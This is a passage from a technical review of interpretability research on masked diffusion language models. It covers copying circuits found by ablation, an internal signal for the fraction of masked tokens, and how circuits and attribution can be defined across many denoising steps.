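Copying was symmetric between directions, so masked training on ordinary text evidently doesn't favor earlier sources when the task is plain copying. There must be another reason why LLaDA and Dream did worst in the prompt experiments when the query came before all the demonstrations. The test doesn't measure whether the small models also prefer nearby text, because the source was always exactly 256 positions away.

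### Searching from a mask

A masked model has to search the context from a mask position, and every mask starts with the same embedding, the vector that represents a token before the first layer. With 26 masks in the text, the network has to find 26 different tokens from starting vectors that differ only in the part that represents position.

Suppose the source contains the five tokens W X A Y R, and the other copy reads W X □ Y R. Catruna and Radoi found that the masked model recovers A as follows:

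1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the mask reads the position to its left and writes "the left neighbour is X" into the residual stream. A next-token head reads the position to its right and writes "the right neighbour is Y". The same two heads write the same information at A.
2. In the second layer, some induction heads match left neighbours and others match right neighbours. The query vector at the mask carries X or Y, the key vector at A carries the same token, and the head's attention goes from the mask to A.
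3. The induction heads copy the identity of A into the stream at the mask, which raises the probability of A there.

The steps are the same when the source comes later in the text, because nothing in the match depends on which copy comes first.

The important difference from the autoregressive circuit is in step 2. In an autoregressive model, the embedding of the visible token can supply the query vector, so the circuit mainly needs K-composition, in which an earlier head's output contributes to a later head's key. The masked model also needs Q-composition, in which an earlier head's output contributes to a later head's query.

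To confirm this, Catruna and Radoi split the attention score into parts. The residual stream at a position is a sum of the token embedding, the position embedding and the outputs of the first-layer heads. If the parts at the mask are u₁, u₂ and so on, and the parts at A are v₁, v₂ and so on, then

$$\mathrm{score}(\text{mask} \to A) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{a}\sum_{b} (W_Q u_a)\cdot(W_K v_b)$$

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce the query and key vectors. Each term shows how much one part of the mask's stream and one part of A's stream contribute to the match.

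This works only if the parts' contributions add together. Ordinary Transformers use LayerNorm, which rescales the stream at each position before every layer and so mixes the contributions. Catruna and Radoi therefore replaced the rescaling in the trained models with a constant, then fine-tuned the models briefly. Induction fell from 4.13 to 3.67 nats in the two-layer models and changed little in the three-layer models.

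In every selected induction head, the largest term came from the same neighbour head supplying both the query and the key. This term added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, and every other term added less than 2.4. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so a term of 2.7 multiplies the weight on A by about 15 before normalisation, and a term of 8.3 multiplies it by about 4,000.

For step 3, they passed token embeddings through an induction head's value and output matrices and converted the result into token scores. In a sample of 26 tokens, attending to a token tended to raise that token's score at the mask. Over the whole vocabulary, one head gave the copied token the highest score for only about a fifth of tokens. Heads in this circuit thus copy by raising the correct token's score, and the increases from several heads add together.

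### Switching the heads off

The weights show only what the heads could do, so Catruna and Radoi used ablation to test whether the behaviour depends on them. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average over control texts, which removes the information specific to the text but keeps the usual size of the output. The table shows the results for the six models without LayerNorm, in nats except for the attention shares.

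| Layers | Forward score | Reverse score | Drop without previous-token head | Drop without next-token head | Attention from mask to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.59 | 3.70 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 25–42% |
| 2 | 3.54 | 3.82 | 2.07 | 1.62 | 25–43% |
| 2 | 3.88 | 3.84 | 2.47 | 1.88 | 34–56% |
| 3 | 4.73 | 4.85 | 3.02 | 3.30 | 44–63% |
| 3 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 3.30 | 2.57 | 56–70% |
| 3 | 4.51 | 4.48 | 3.00 | 2.16 | 53–65% |

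Every model had one dominant previous-token head, one dominant next-token head, and four or five induction heads in the second layer. The last column gives the range over those induction heads. The next-highest head put only about 3% of its attention on the source, so the induction heads are easy to distinguish from the rest. In the two-layer models, removing a single neighbour head lowered the log-probability of the right token by about 2 nats, making it roughly seven times less likely.

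In several models, the two drops add up to more than the whole score. Catruna and Radoi explain that both ablations disrupt the same copying step. Losing the information from one side also makes the other side's information less effective, so the two heads aren't independent halves of the circuit.

Prompts with conflicting evidence show that the left and right neighbours can each still steer the prediction. In these prompts, the gap was X □ Y and the text contained two partial matches. X A Q shares the gap's left neighbour and supports A, while J B Y shares its right neighbour and supports B. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability, with A at most 1.4 times as likely as B. When both matches supported A, it was 8 to 16 times as likely as B. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction toward B, and removing the next-token head shifted it toward A, as expected from the proposed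 circuit.

### How much the second side is worth

A masked model can use context on both sides of a mask, and comparing these matched models shows how much that helps. Catruna and Radoi controlled which tokens were visible within four places of the mask and left the source copy intact. They kept the total number of masks the same by adding or removing masks farther away.

With only the left neighbours visible, the two-layer masked model scored 2.23 nats, well below the autoregressive model's 3.46. With both sides visible, it scored 4.39, close to the sum of its two one-sided scores. The masked model's advantage thus comes from having more neighbours to use, and it uses the left neighbours less effectively than the autoregressive model does.

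Part of that deficit may arise because a masked diffusion model learns to generate tokens in every order, so little of its training is on left-to-right prediction. At any masking rate, no more than one masked token in 256 has four visible tokens on its left and four masks on its right. An autoregressive model predicts from left-hand context alone at every position in training.

Another experiment varied how much of the text around the gap matched the source. The score was 0.03 nats with no matching neighbours, 2.28 with one on each side and 4.29 with two on each side. Longer matches added almost nothing, so the effective window is five tokens wide, counting the gap. The score of 0.03 also rules out the possibility that the model had simply learned to look exactly 256 places away, because it would then have found the answer without any matching neighbours.

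Comparing the two experiments suggests that the number of matching neighbours matters more than which side they are on. The model scored about 2.2 nats when it could see only the left side, where the window covers two tokens, and about 2.3 with one matching token on each side. With four matching tokens, two per side, it scored 4.3 to 4.4 in both experiments.

In random text, a single neighbour is usually enough to identify the source, but a second one still helps. Catruna and Radoi explain that extra matches sharpen the attention. As a rough illustration, suppose the source scores 5 and the other 511 positions score 0. The source then receives 22% of the attention, because the small weights on the other positions add up. If a further match raises its score to 7, it receives 68%. Weaker first-layer heads that read two places to the left or right supply the extra match, and removing one of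 them raises the loss by 0.4 to 0.7 nats.

In ordinary text, unlike in sequences of random tokens, a pair such as "of □ the" may occur dozens of times in a long prompt with different words in the gap, so a five-token window would often leave several candidates. Catruna and Radoi expect that models with more heads and layers may learn a wider window.

### From one pass to a whole answer

The main test resembles the end of generation more than the beginning, because only about 5% of the tokens are masks and each mask has a visible token on both sides. When LLaDA starts an answer, the whole answer region is masked. With a window of two tokens on each side, only the masks at the edge of that region have any visible neighbours.

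Catruna and Radoi's corruption test shows that this circuit depends much more on whether the tokens next to the gap are visible than on how many tokens are masked overall. When they masked up to 90% of the tokens but kept the two nearest neighbours on each side visible, the score of the two-layer models rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71 nats. When they masked the nearby tokens instead, it fell to about 0.5 nats.

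If LLaDA copied only in this way, it would have to write a quotation from the prompt outward from visible text, using each committed token as a clue for the masks beside it. Two of the decoding records fit this. Writing starts next to visible text, and Kim and Ye found that their measure of a passage's influence is highest beside tokens the sampler has just committed. But a model that relied on ordinary grammar would also be more certain next to visible words, so the records aren't evidence for this circuit in particular.

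A deeper network, such as the 32-layer LLaDA, may be able to copy further in a single pass. In the three-layer models, some heads in the last layer read the output of the second-layer induction heads. In principle, a token predicted at one mask could then serve as a neighbour for the next mask before the sampler commits any tokens.

LLaDA can probably also copy by position. In tests by Kang and colleagues, LLaDA 1.5 copied whole lists in one step with only the brackets and commas visible, as their formulas predicted. Every item in such a list has a comma or bracket on each side, so the items can't be distinguished by their neighbours, and the network must have used their positions in the list.

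The word-reversal example from the first section shows a more basic limit. Before the last step, the query reads "key jar bed fan →" and the answer region reads "fan □ jar key". The circuit would raise the probability of the token that follows "fan" in the query, which is the arrow, and of the token that precedes "jar", which is "key". Both are wrong. The right word, "bed", has the same two neighbours in the query as the gap has in the answer, but on opposite sides.

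To find "bed", a head would have to match the left neighbour at the mask with the right neighbour at the source. The small models' weights contain no strong term of this kind, as expected, since ordinary text rarely repeats phrases backwards. Even with such a head, the network would still have to infer from the demonstrations that this prompt calls for reversal.

### The fraction of masks as an implicit timestep

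The circuit uses only nearby tokens, but the small models also encode the fraction of the whole text that is masked. Catruna and Radoi trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates this fraction from the residual stream vector at a single position. Before the first layer, the probe explained none of the variation in the fraction, since one token carries no information about the rest. After the first attention layer, it explained 82–91% at both masked and visible positions.

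A single attention head could compute such a fraction, though Catruna and Radoi don't identify which heads do it. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 512 positions and 128 of them are masks, a quarter of its output is the mask's value vector. The size of that part would give the fraction.

The fraction of masked tokens affects predictions. When the experimenters kept the tokens near a gap fixed and masked more distant tokens, the entropy of the prediction rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. This increase alone is ambiguous, because masking distant tokens also removes information about the topic, which would make even an ideal predictor less certain.

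Activation patching separates the two effects. Catruna and Radoi ran the network on a heavily masked text and a lightly masked one. At the predicted position, they copied the part of the stream that encodes the fraction from the heavily masked run into the lightly masked run. No token changed, but the entropy rose by an average of about 40% of the difference between the two runs, with a range of 13% to 88% across the six models. A random change of the same size had little effect. The patch altered only one position after the first layer, so later layers could partly correct it using information from the other positions.

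An ideal predictor wouldn't need this fraction, but a small network can't weigh all the visible evidence exactly. The fraction gives the network a simple estimate of how much evidence it has, so it can make less confident predictions when little text is visible and more confident ones as masks disappear.

Large masked models carry a similar signal. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on LLaDA 1.5 and Dream to predict the share of the answer region the sampler had already filled. Nonlinear probes explained more than half of the variation in every layer of LLaDA, and results for Dream were similar. Linear probes worked in the early and middle layers but failed in the last ones.

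They then changed the signal while the model was generating text. For each layer, they averaged the residual stream separately at 100 stages of generation. To make a state at stage t resemble one at stage s, they replaced one average with the other:

$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h - \mu_t + \mu_s$$

Moving the state toward a later stage made both models more confident, and moving it toward an earlier stage made them less so. The effect was strongest near the end of the network. When Rulli and colleagues changed an early layer instead, later layers mostly restored the original signal, as one would expect if the network recomputes it repeatedly. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with the signal held at one stage, in layer 29 of LLaDA and layer 25 of Dream.

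| Stage imposed | None | 1 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 1.5 | 84.3 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| Dream | 68.8 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 56.9 | 23.1 |

LLaDA was barely affected. Dream's accuracy collapsed at stage 100, mostly because it produced end-of-text tokens too early, and one such token near the start can fill the rest of the answer with padding. So the signal in the averages reflects both the count and which tokens are typical of each stage, such as end-of-text tokens near the end. Rulli and colleagues acknowledge that the two are mixed together. The test in the small models is cleaner because it kept the nearby text fixed.

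The signal affects samplers that use confidence. If a network becomes more confident only because more of the answer is filled, a sampler with a fixed confidence threshold will commit more tokens per step late in a run, even where the evidence for each token is no better. The sampler may also pass over a correct token at an early step because the number of remaining masks keeps the network's confidence below the threshold.

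It might also help explain why extra masks lower LLaDA's accuracy in a single step, but only if LLaDA tracks the share of the whole input that is masked. That share rose with extra masks in those tests, while the share of the answer already filled stayed at zero because the entire answer region was masked, whether it had one mask or 200. An experimenter could test the explanation by adding masks while holding this signal at its original value and seeing whether accuracy recovers. Lower confidence alone wouldn't explain the drop, because accuracy falls only when a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

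### What researchers have tested in LLaDA and Dream

The copying experiments cover only tiny networks without MLPs, random text and single passes. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether LLaDA or Dream contains the same induction circuit. An experimenter could test LLaDA fairly simply by giving it repeated random tokens, finding the heads that attend from a mask to the source, and ablating them along with any early heads that read the neighbouring positions. Dream predicts each token from the position before it, so it could keep more of the autoregressive circuit. A later section on converted models examines this possibility.

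Several studies have examined parts of this process in these larger models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* found the closest parallel to the circuit's first step by tracing how LLaDA recalls a fact such as a person's birthplace. Restoring first-layer attention recovered 24% of the lost answer probability, restoring the MLPs in the next eight layers recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. When the experimenters restricted first-layer attention so that the subject's name could attend only to the words stating the relation, such as "was born in", 84% of the layer's effect remained, compared with 3% when the name could attend only to itself.

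The same thing happened when the object was visible and the subject hidden, so LLaDA's first layer can bring in context from either side, like the first layer of the small models. In LLaDA, however, the information goes to a visible name rather than a mask, and the network then looks up a fact in its weights. The evidence for this first step is also mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which used a different version of the tracing method, reports a secondary early attention effect in Dream and Qwen but not in LLaDA.

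Jeon and Ham (2026), in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, test something closer to the circuit's second step, because their task requires the model to use evidence in the prompt. They wrote synthetic documents with a gap in the middle and evidence at varying distances on both sides. They then computed the average distance over which each head in LLaDA attends. The heads' ranking by this distance was nearly the same from one document to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. Finally, they switched off either the quarter of heads in each layer with the longest average distance or the quarter with the shortest.

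Switching off the far-reaching heads lowered accuracy much more, especially when the evidence was distant. Strengthening part of those heads' output raised accuracy, most of all at long distances. So LLaDA depends on particular heads to bring in distant context, which the attention-map studies alone could not establish.

Based on the copying circuit, we would expect removing the short-range heads to do more damage. In the small models, removing one neighbour head usually cuts the score by more than half, because the induction heads then have less to match. LLaDA may have spare neighbour heads outside the quarter that Jeon and Ham switched off, or it may find the evidence by matching names elsewhere in the document. Jeon and Ham's measure also counts a head as far-reaching if it only attends to a distant sink. Neither the short-range nor the far-reaching heads can therefore be equated with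 a part of the circuit.

Another reason for caution is that predictions seem to develop differently in large and small models. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) used a "logit lens", which converts a middle layer's residual stream into token predictions as if it came from the last layer. In two small diffusion models, these predictions approached the final output gradually over layers and denoising steps, but in LLaDA and Dream they changed abruptly at certain layers. A two-layer network has too few layers for such a pattern, so its circuit can't show where in LLaDA's 32 layers copying would take place.

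### Inferring a task rather than copying an answer

Copying can't explain in-context learning when the answer appears nowhere in the prompt. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studied such a case in a small network with causal attention. Each prompt contained four labeled items followed by a new item. The labels came from one of three possible assignments, so the network had to work out which one applied and then recall the new item's label under it.

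The network learned this in three stages. At first it used only the new item and was right 30–40% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three assignments. Then it also used the labels, but not the items they belonged to, and accuracy rose to about 75%. In the last stage, the first layer combined each item with its label, the second layer used the combined pairs, and accuracy reached 100%.

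That first-layer step is what a previous-token head does in the induction circuit. A masked model has neighbour heads on both sides, so it could perhaps combine pairs the same way whether the label comes before or after the item. Minegishi and colleagues studied only causal attention, and no matching experiment exists for masked models.

Researchers have found that a single vector can carry much of the inferred task in large autoregressive models. To get this task vector, they run a prompt with demonstrations and save the residual stream at the last separator, such as the final arrow in "hot → cold, big →". They then copy the vector into a prompt that has a new query but no demonstrations. If the model answers with an opposite, the vector has carried the task over. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that this vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations.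 *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tested function vectors, which are related vectors made by summing the outputs of selected attention heads, and found that they tend to work only when taken from separators just before an answer.

Nobody appears to have published this test for LLaDA or Dream either. LLaDA makes its predictions at the masks, so the separator might not be the right place to look. In the word-reversal example, an experimenter could save the vectors at the arrow and at all four masks, copy each set into a prompt without demonstrations, and see which set makes the model reverse the words.

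The result would also depend on which denoising steps receive the task vector. A vector copied in only at the first step influences later steps only through the token the sampler commits. If that token is "key" in fourth place, six arrangements of the words are still possible, and the model would have no demonstrations to help it choose among them. The experimenter would therefore have to compare copying the vector once with copying it at every step.

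## What counts as a circuit when the network runs many times

Anyone looking for a circuit in a masked diffusion model has to choose whether to study one denoising step or all of them, just as copying a task vector into one step is a different intervention from copying it into every step. By definition, a circuit is enough to produce a given behaviour. That definition is clear when the behaviour is a single predicted token, which takes one run of the network, but less clear when it is a whole answer, which takes many runs with the sampler acting between them.

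Autoregressive models also run many times, once per token, but circuit research usually studies the prediction of one next token, such as the name that completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to", so it only has to explain one run. Isolating one run is harder with masked diffusion models, because the network predicts a token many times before the sampler commits it, and the order in which the sampler commits tokens varies.

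Activation patching, the usual test for circuits, works in two directions. Putting a value from a corrupted run into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, and putting a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). Researchers call these directions "noising" and "denoising", but neither term refers to the diffusion model's denoising steps, so "corrupting" and "restoring" are clearer here.

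### Three definitions

A single-step circuit explains one pass of the network. The researcher fixes the input, including which answer positions are masked, and looks for the components that produce the prediction. Catruna and Radoi's copying circuit is of this type, as are the traces of factual recall in larger models. For example, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* repeated its LLaDA trace on Dream with 432 examples. Attention at the subject's name mattered in layers 0 to 5, attention at the words stating the relation mattered around layers 18 to 23, and the mask position mattered most in the top layers. These results show where recall happens, but not how it changes during generation.

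A circuit defined for a single denoising step may not apply to other mask patterns. A four-token answer has 15 patterns with at least one mask, and the network may use different components for each. A single-step definition also treats the visible answer tokens as given, so it leaves out how the prompt helped to produce them.

A step-averaged circuit covers a whole run. The researcher scores every connection at every step, averages each connection's scores and keeps the connections with the highest averages. Averaging can hide a connection that matters only briefly. If a connection scores 0.8 at one step out of 12 and zero at the rest, its average is 0.07, lower than that of a connection scoring 0.1 throughout. If the scores are signed, a positive effect at one step can also cancel a negative effect at another. The resulting circuit may combine connections that never work in the same pass,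 so it might not be sufficient at any single step.

An unrolled circuit treats each step's copy of a component as a separate node. A two-layer network with 16 heads per layer has 32 heads, so a four-step run has 128 head nodes. With the standard sampler, the only links between steps are the sampler and the tokens it commits. Caching the prompt adds more links, because later steps read keys and values from an earlier pass. So the same weights can have different graphs under different decoding programs.

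Unrolling the denoising steps into one graph leaves out the least, but the graph describes only one run. If another prompt changes the order in which positions are filled, a position may be masked at step 2 in one run and already filled in the other, so the nodes in the two graphs no longer correspond. The graph also becomes very large, and a head that does the same job at every step appears as a separate node each time.

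### The sampler chooses a position and a token

In an unrolled graph, the sampler is a node that receives the predictions for every masked position. When it commits the most confident prediction first, one token at a time, it makes two choices:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,\max_v\,p_i(v), \qquad x_{i^*} = \arg\max_v\,p_{i^*}(v)$$

Here p_i(v) is the probability of token v at position i. The prompt can affect both choices. In the word-reversal example, a demonstration that raised "fan" from 0.62 to 0.75 at the first step would have made the sampler commit it before "key", without changing the most likely token at any position.

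A head that affects only one position can therefore influence all the others by changing which token the network receives next. The order in which tokens are unmasked can have a large effect on accuracy. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran Dream on 800 GSM8K problems, unmasking one token per step. Dream solved 8% of them in random order, and 56% and 59% with two confidence-based orders.

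To separate the effect of the predicted tokens from the effect of the unmasking order, an experimenter could corrupt the prompt but force the sampler to follow the order of the clean run. Any remaining effect would have to come from the predicted tokens. Running the clean prompt in the order of the corrupted run would show the effect of order alone.

### Direct and mediated effects in an invented example

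Suppose a passage in the prompt says that an event took place in New York, and a corrupted version says Los Angeles. The correct answer has two tokens, and the sampler always fills the first position at step 1 and the second at step 2. The experimenter can corrupt the passage at either step. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Passage at step 1 | Passage at step 2 | First token | Probability of "York" |
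|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | New | 0.90 |
| clean | corrupted | New | 0.70 |
| corrupted | clean | Los | 0.40 |
| corrupted | corrupted | Los | 0.05 |

The passage can influence the second token directly, when the network reads it at step 2, or through the first token, which is the mediated effect. The four probabilities give:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= 0.90 - 0.05 = 0.85\\
\text{direct effect} &= 0.90 - 0.70 = 0.20\\
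\text{mediated effect} &= 0.90 - 0.40 = 0.50\\
\text{interaction} &= 0.85 - 0.20 - 0.50 = 0.15
\end{aligned}$$

The interaction is the extra loss when both routes fail, because neither can then make up for the other. The model can often write "York" after "New" even if the passage is corrupted, and it can sometimes do so after "Los" if the passage is clean.

Restoring the passage gives different numbers from corrupting it. When the passage is corrupted at both steps, the probability is 0.05. Restoring it only at step 2 raises the probability to 0.40, a gain of 0.35, and restoring it only at step 1 raises the probability to 0.70, a gain of 0.65. Each gain is 0.15 larger than the loss from corrupting the same step because it includes the interaction. Experimenters who report how much a step matters should therefore state whether they restored or corrupted the passage.

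A circuit for step 2 with "New" held in place can explain only the passage's direct effect, which is 0.20 out of 0.85, or about 24%. It would include heads that read the passage at step 2 and heads that use "New" to predict "York". It would leave out a head that found "New York" in the passage at step 1 and did nothing afterwards, even though the mediated effect of 0.50 might depend on that head. A step-averaged circuit could include the head, but it wouldn't show that the head affects "York" through "New".

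It would be a mistake to conclude from step 2 alone that the answer depends mostly on the model's own text and hardly at all on the passage. Nguyen (2026) calls this the self-attribution fallacy in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. In an autoregressive model answering 120 questions, the model's own tokens received 29% of the credit for the next token, compared with 25% for the question. These figures are for predicting the next token, and don't show that the question mattered less to the answer as a whole, because it also helped produce the earlier tokens.

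Nguyen separates three questions about diffusion models: what explains the prediction at one step, which steps matter most for the final output, and which parts of the prompt explain that output. He points out that the score of the final output doesn't split naturally into one score per step. The example shows why, since the 0.15 interaction doesn't belong to either step alone.

How the experimenter corrupts the prompt also matters. Masking it is attractive because, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues, masked training teaches a network to represent missing information at a position. But extra masks can themselves affect the prediction, so it is safer to swap one city name for another with the same number of tokens.

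### Why gradients stop at the sampler

Patching every connection separately can take thousands of runs. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025). It multiplies the change in an internal value by the gradient of the output:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

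Here a is the internal value and F is the output score. The estimate works only if F changes smoothly with a, which it does not when the sampler picks the most likely token. In the city example, let p be the probability of "New" at step 1, with "Los" as the only alternative and the passage kept clean at step 2. The probability of "York" is then 0.90 if p is above one half and 0.40 if it is below. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 does not change the probability of "York", so the gradient is zero. A gradient method applied to the whole run would therefore give step 1 zero effect on "York" and miss the entire mediated effect.

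If the sampler draws tokens at random, the average probability of "York" over many runs is 0.40 + 0.50p. This average changes smoothly with p, and its slope is the mediated effect, 0.50. But each run contains a discrete draw, so an ordinary backward pass can't recover the slope. The choice of position causes the same problem. The safest solution is to change the internal value, let the sampler choose again and rerun all the later steps, which takes much more computation.

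Most gradient methods avoid the problem by holding the committed tokens fixed. Nguyen tested integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Its attributions should add up to the total change in output. They did not add up well in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, if the model chose its subnetworks again along the path. In Steerling-8B, the masked diffusion model built by Madsen and colleagues, the error shrank as the path was divided more finely. The calculation worked better there because the sampler's choices were already fixed, but the explanation therefore leaves those choices out.

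The same limit applies to Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, who compute integrated gradients for each layer and denoising step. Their attributions for a step t add up to

$$F_t(X_t, C) - F_t(X_t, \varnothing)$$

where C is the prompt, ∅ is the same prompt with every token masked, and X_t is the partly written answer. They describe this difference as the causal effect of inserting the prompt. Since both terms contain the same partial answer, it is only the direct effect at that step.

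The method was tested on DiffuGPT-M, a small model converted from GPT-2. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of facts in the prompt to choose between two answers. When it chose correctly, the support for its choice was concentrated on the facts in the chain, well above a random baseline. This concentration declined over the denoising steps. By the later steps, the partly written answer may already have contained the result, but the method can't show whether it did.

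In another task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the attributions were zero at 22.3% of the steps, mostly early ones. The score in this task covers only tokens the model has already committed, so it gives no information about the prompt before the first commitment. Aswal and Hudelot present their method as a first check that takes little compute, to be run before causal tests, which is a reasonable use for it.

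### One step for some tasks, an average for others

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares the circuits of converted models with those of the autoregressive models they came from. It defines a circuit as the 1,000 connections with the largest scores under a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The number of denoising steps depended on the length of the answer.

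| Task | Steps for Dream | Steps for DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient of an object | 1 | 1 |
| Complete a later year | 2 | 2 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 3 | 4 |
| Countdown | 12 | 13 |

For tasks with more than one step, they found a circuit at each step and combined the scores. The number of steps in the year task is slightly unclear, because the main text gives one but the appendix describes an average over two.

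Using one step for the name task is sensible because the answer is a single token. The run ends when the sampler commits that token, so the single-step, step-averaged and unrolled circuits are all the same. They differ in Countdown, where each part of the arithmetic expression can affect the rest. The averaged circuit may show which connections the model uses for Countdown, but not how an early number influences a later one.

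The choice also complicates comparisons between tasks. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion changes circuits more in tasks that depend on the whole sequence. These tasks also have the most steps in their study, so averaging could account for part of the difference. They could check this by filling in all but one token of a Countdown answer and finding the circuit for that token alone. Countdown would then use a single step, like the name task.

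To justify averaging, Kong and colleagues report that more than 70% of the selected attention heads and MLPs are the same from one step to another, and that most of the variation is in the connections between them. How strongly the 70% figure supports averaging depends on how many components are selected, because larger selections overlap more by chance. Two steps that each selected 100 of 800 components at random would share about 12% of their selections, and if each selected 600, they would share 75%.

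The variation in connections is a bigger problem, because the study uses shared connections to measure how much of the old circuit survives. Interpreting that measure requires a baseline, which is the overlap between steps of the converted model. Suppose the converted and original models share 333 of their 1,000 strongest connections. If two steps of the converted model share 900, conversion has probably changed a lot. But if they also share only about 333, the two models differ no more than those steps do.

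Averaging also gives every step equal weight, even though some steps matter more than others. *DACA-GRPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for diffusion language models, scores each step by how much the newly revealed tokens improve the model's predictions. It treats a few steps as decisive and others as routine. Weighting circuit scores the same way might help, but raw improvements tend to be larger late in the run, when more context is visible. *DACA-GRPO* adjusts for this by comparing each improvement with others at the same step.

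It is also unclear whether the averaged circuit can produce a whole answer. Kong and colleagues report a faithfulness score of 0.6 for their 1,000 connections. Such scores usually measure how much of the full model's performance the circuit recovers alone. Errors can build up over a run. A circuit that matched the full model's choice 95% of the time at each step would match all 12 choices only 54% of the time, if the errors were independent. The most direct test would be to run the entire generation with only the circuit active and check the final answers.

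### Matching heads, connections and features across steps

Heads are the easiest components to match across steps because each head has the same weights at every step. But a head can do different work when its input changes. For example, a head that finds a city in the passage at step 1 may read the committed "New" at step 2. Matching connections is stricter because both ends have to be the same, but a connection can also carry different information at different steps.

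Learned features are a third option, and they come closer to describing the information itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Some of these directions, called features, correspond to concepts a person can name, such as mentions of the Internet of Things. If the same feature is active at two steps, the network is probably representing similar information at both, even if different heads produced it.

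Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Dream and LLaDA at six layers in each model, with separate autoencoders for masked and visible positions. Each autoencoder has about 16,000 features. Feature numbers in the masked set don't correspond to those in the visible set, so it is easier to compare features while a position stays masked than to compare them before and after the sampler fills it.

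They also tested whether the autoencoders preserve the information the network uses, by replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction and measuring the loss on masked tokens. In Qwen2.5, this usually raised the loss, as expected, because a reconstruction loses information. But in the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, it could lower the loss when the autoencoder used only a few features per vector.

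The reconstruction may have lowered the loss by removing detail that the later layers used badly. But reconstruction accuracy rose with the number of features, and the loss improved where accuracy was lowest, so a lower loss is not evidence that the autoencoder copied the network faithfully. A circuit found in the reconstructed network could describe a slightly better predictor than the original, so researchers would need to check it in the original too.

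Wang and colleagues then followed the most active features in Dream on GSM8K from step to step. When tokens were decoded in random order, the features changed little. In the two confidence-based orders, features at masked positions changed more at the start of the run and then settled, while features in deep layers kept changing after the sampler had fixed the token. Wang and colleagues suggest that these changes may be a useful sign of a good decoding order. The evidence is weak because they compared only three orders, two of which behaved alike. The orders also led to different partial answers, which alone could change the features.

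The results show that the vector at a committed position keeps changing in response to new text elsewhere, so an unrolled circuit should include committed positions at later steps.

*Steering Without Breaking* also found differences in timing. It compared how active features were on positions still to be filled and on visible text. In LLaDA, topic features were more active on unfilled positions in layers 8 to 14 and on visible text in deeper layers. In Dream, features for topic, sentiment and formality showed no clear preference for either during about the first 75% of the run. Averaging over all of Dream's steps would therefore give most of the weight to the period without a clear preference.

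Adding a feature's direction to the residual stream can test whether the feature affects the output. Wang and colleagues did this at each of 30 denoising steps and measured how much more the text expressed the feature, adjusted for fluency. In deep layers, the diffusion models usually scored two to ten times as high as the autoregressive models. However, because the intervention changes the same layer at all 30 steps, it can't show which step mattered. Adding the direction at only one step per run would show whether the feature has to act before a particular token is committed.

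### What looped transformers add

Looped transformers raise a similar problem because they run the same layers several times within a single prediction. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) distinguishes layers with their own weights from "virtual layers", which include every repetition. Two layers repeated eight times make 16 virtual layers. By the same count, LLaDA's 32 layers make 8,192 virtual layers in a run of 256 steps.

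The paper found that each loop repeats the stages an ordinary transformer goes through once over its full depth. This supports looking for the same circuit in every loop, but only when the internal states stay stable. In unstable models, the stages changed from one loop to the next. A masked diffusion model's input changes between steps, so researchers can't assume its internal states will stay stable.

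Interventions on looped models also have to cover the right number of loops. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) treated each repetition as a separate layer in two models. Ouro, which runs 48 layers four times, rebuilt its internal content in every loop, so ablations had to cover all the remaining loops. In Huginn, which runs a four-layer core 16 times, content carried forward from one loop to the next, but interventions worked only within a window of about two loops.

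A masked diffusion model is more like Ouro in this respect, since it rebuilds its internal vectors from the tokens at every step. If an experimenter ablates a head at one step and the sampler's choice stays the same, the rest of an ordinary run is unaffected. If the choice changes, the new token stays in the input for the rest of the run, even after the head is restored.

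## Converted models: which autoregressive circuits survive

Dream and DiffuLLaMA began as autoregressive models, so researchers can compare each of their heads with the original. They can't do this for LLaDA, which has no earlier version. Head 24 in layer 24 of Dream, for example, started masked training with the same weights as the same head in Qwen2.5. If it still does the same job, conversion has preserved part of an autoregressive circuit.

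### How conversion works

Developers convert an autoregressive model by keeping its weights, removing the causal mask so that every position can attend to every other, and continuing training on text with some tokens masked. The architecture hardly changes. For example, *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026), a recipe for Qwen-style models, removes the causal mask with a single setting in the code.

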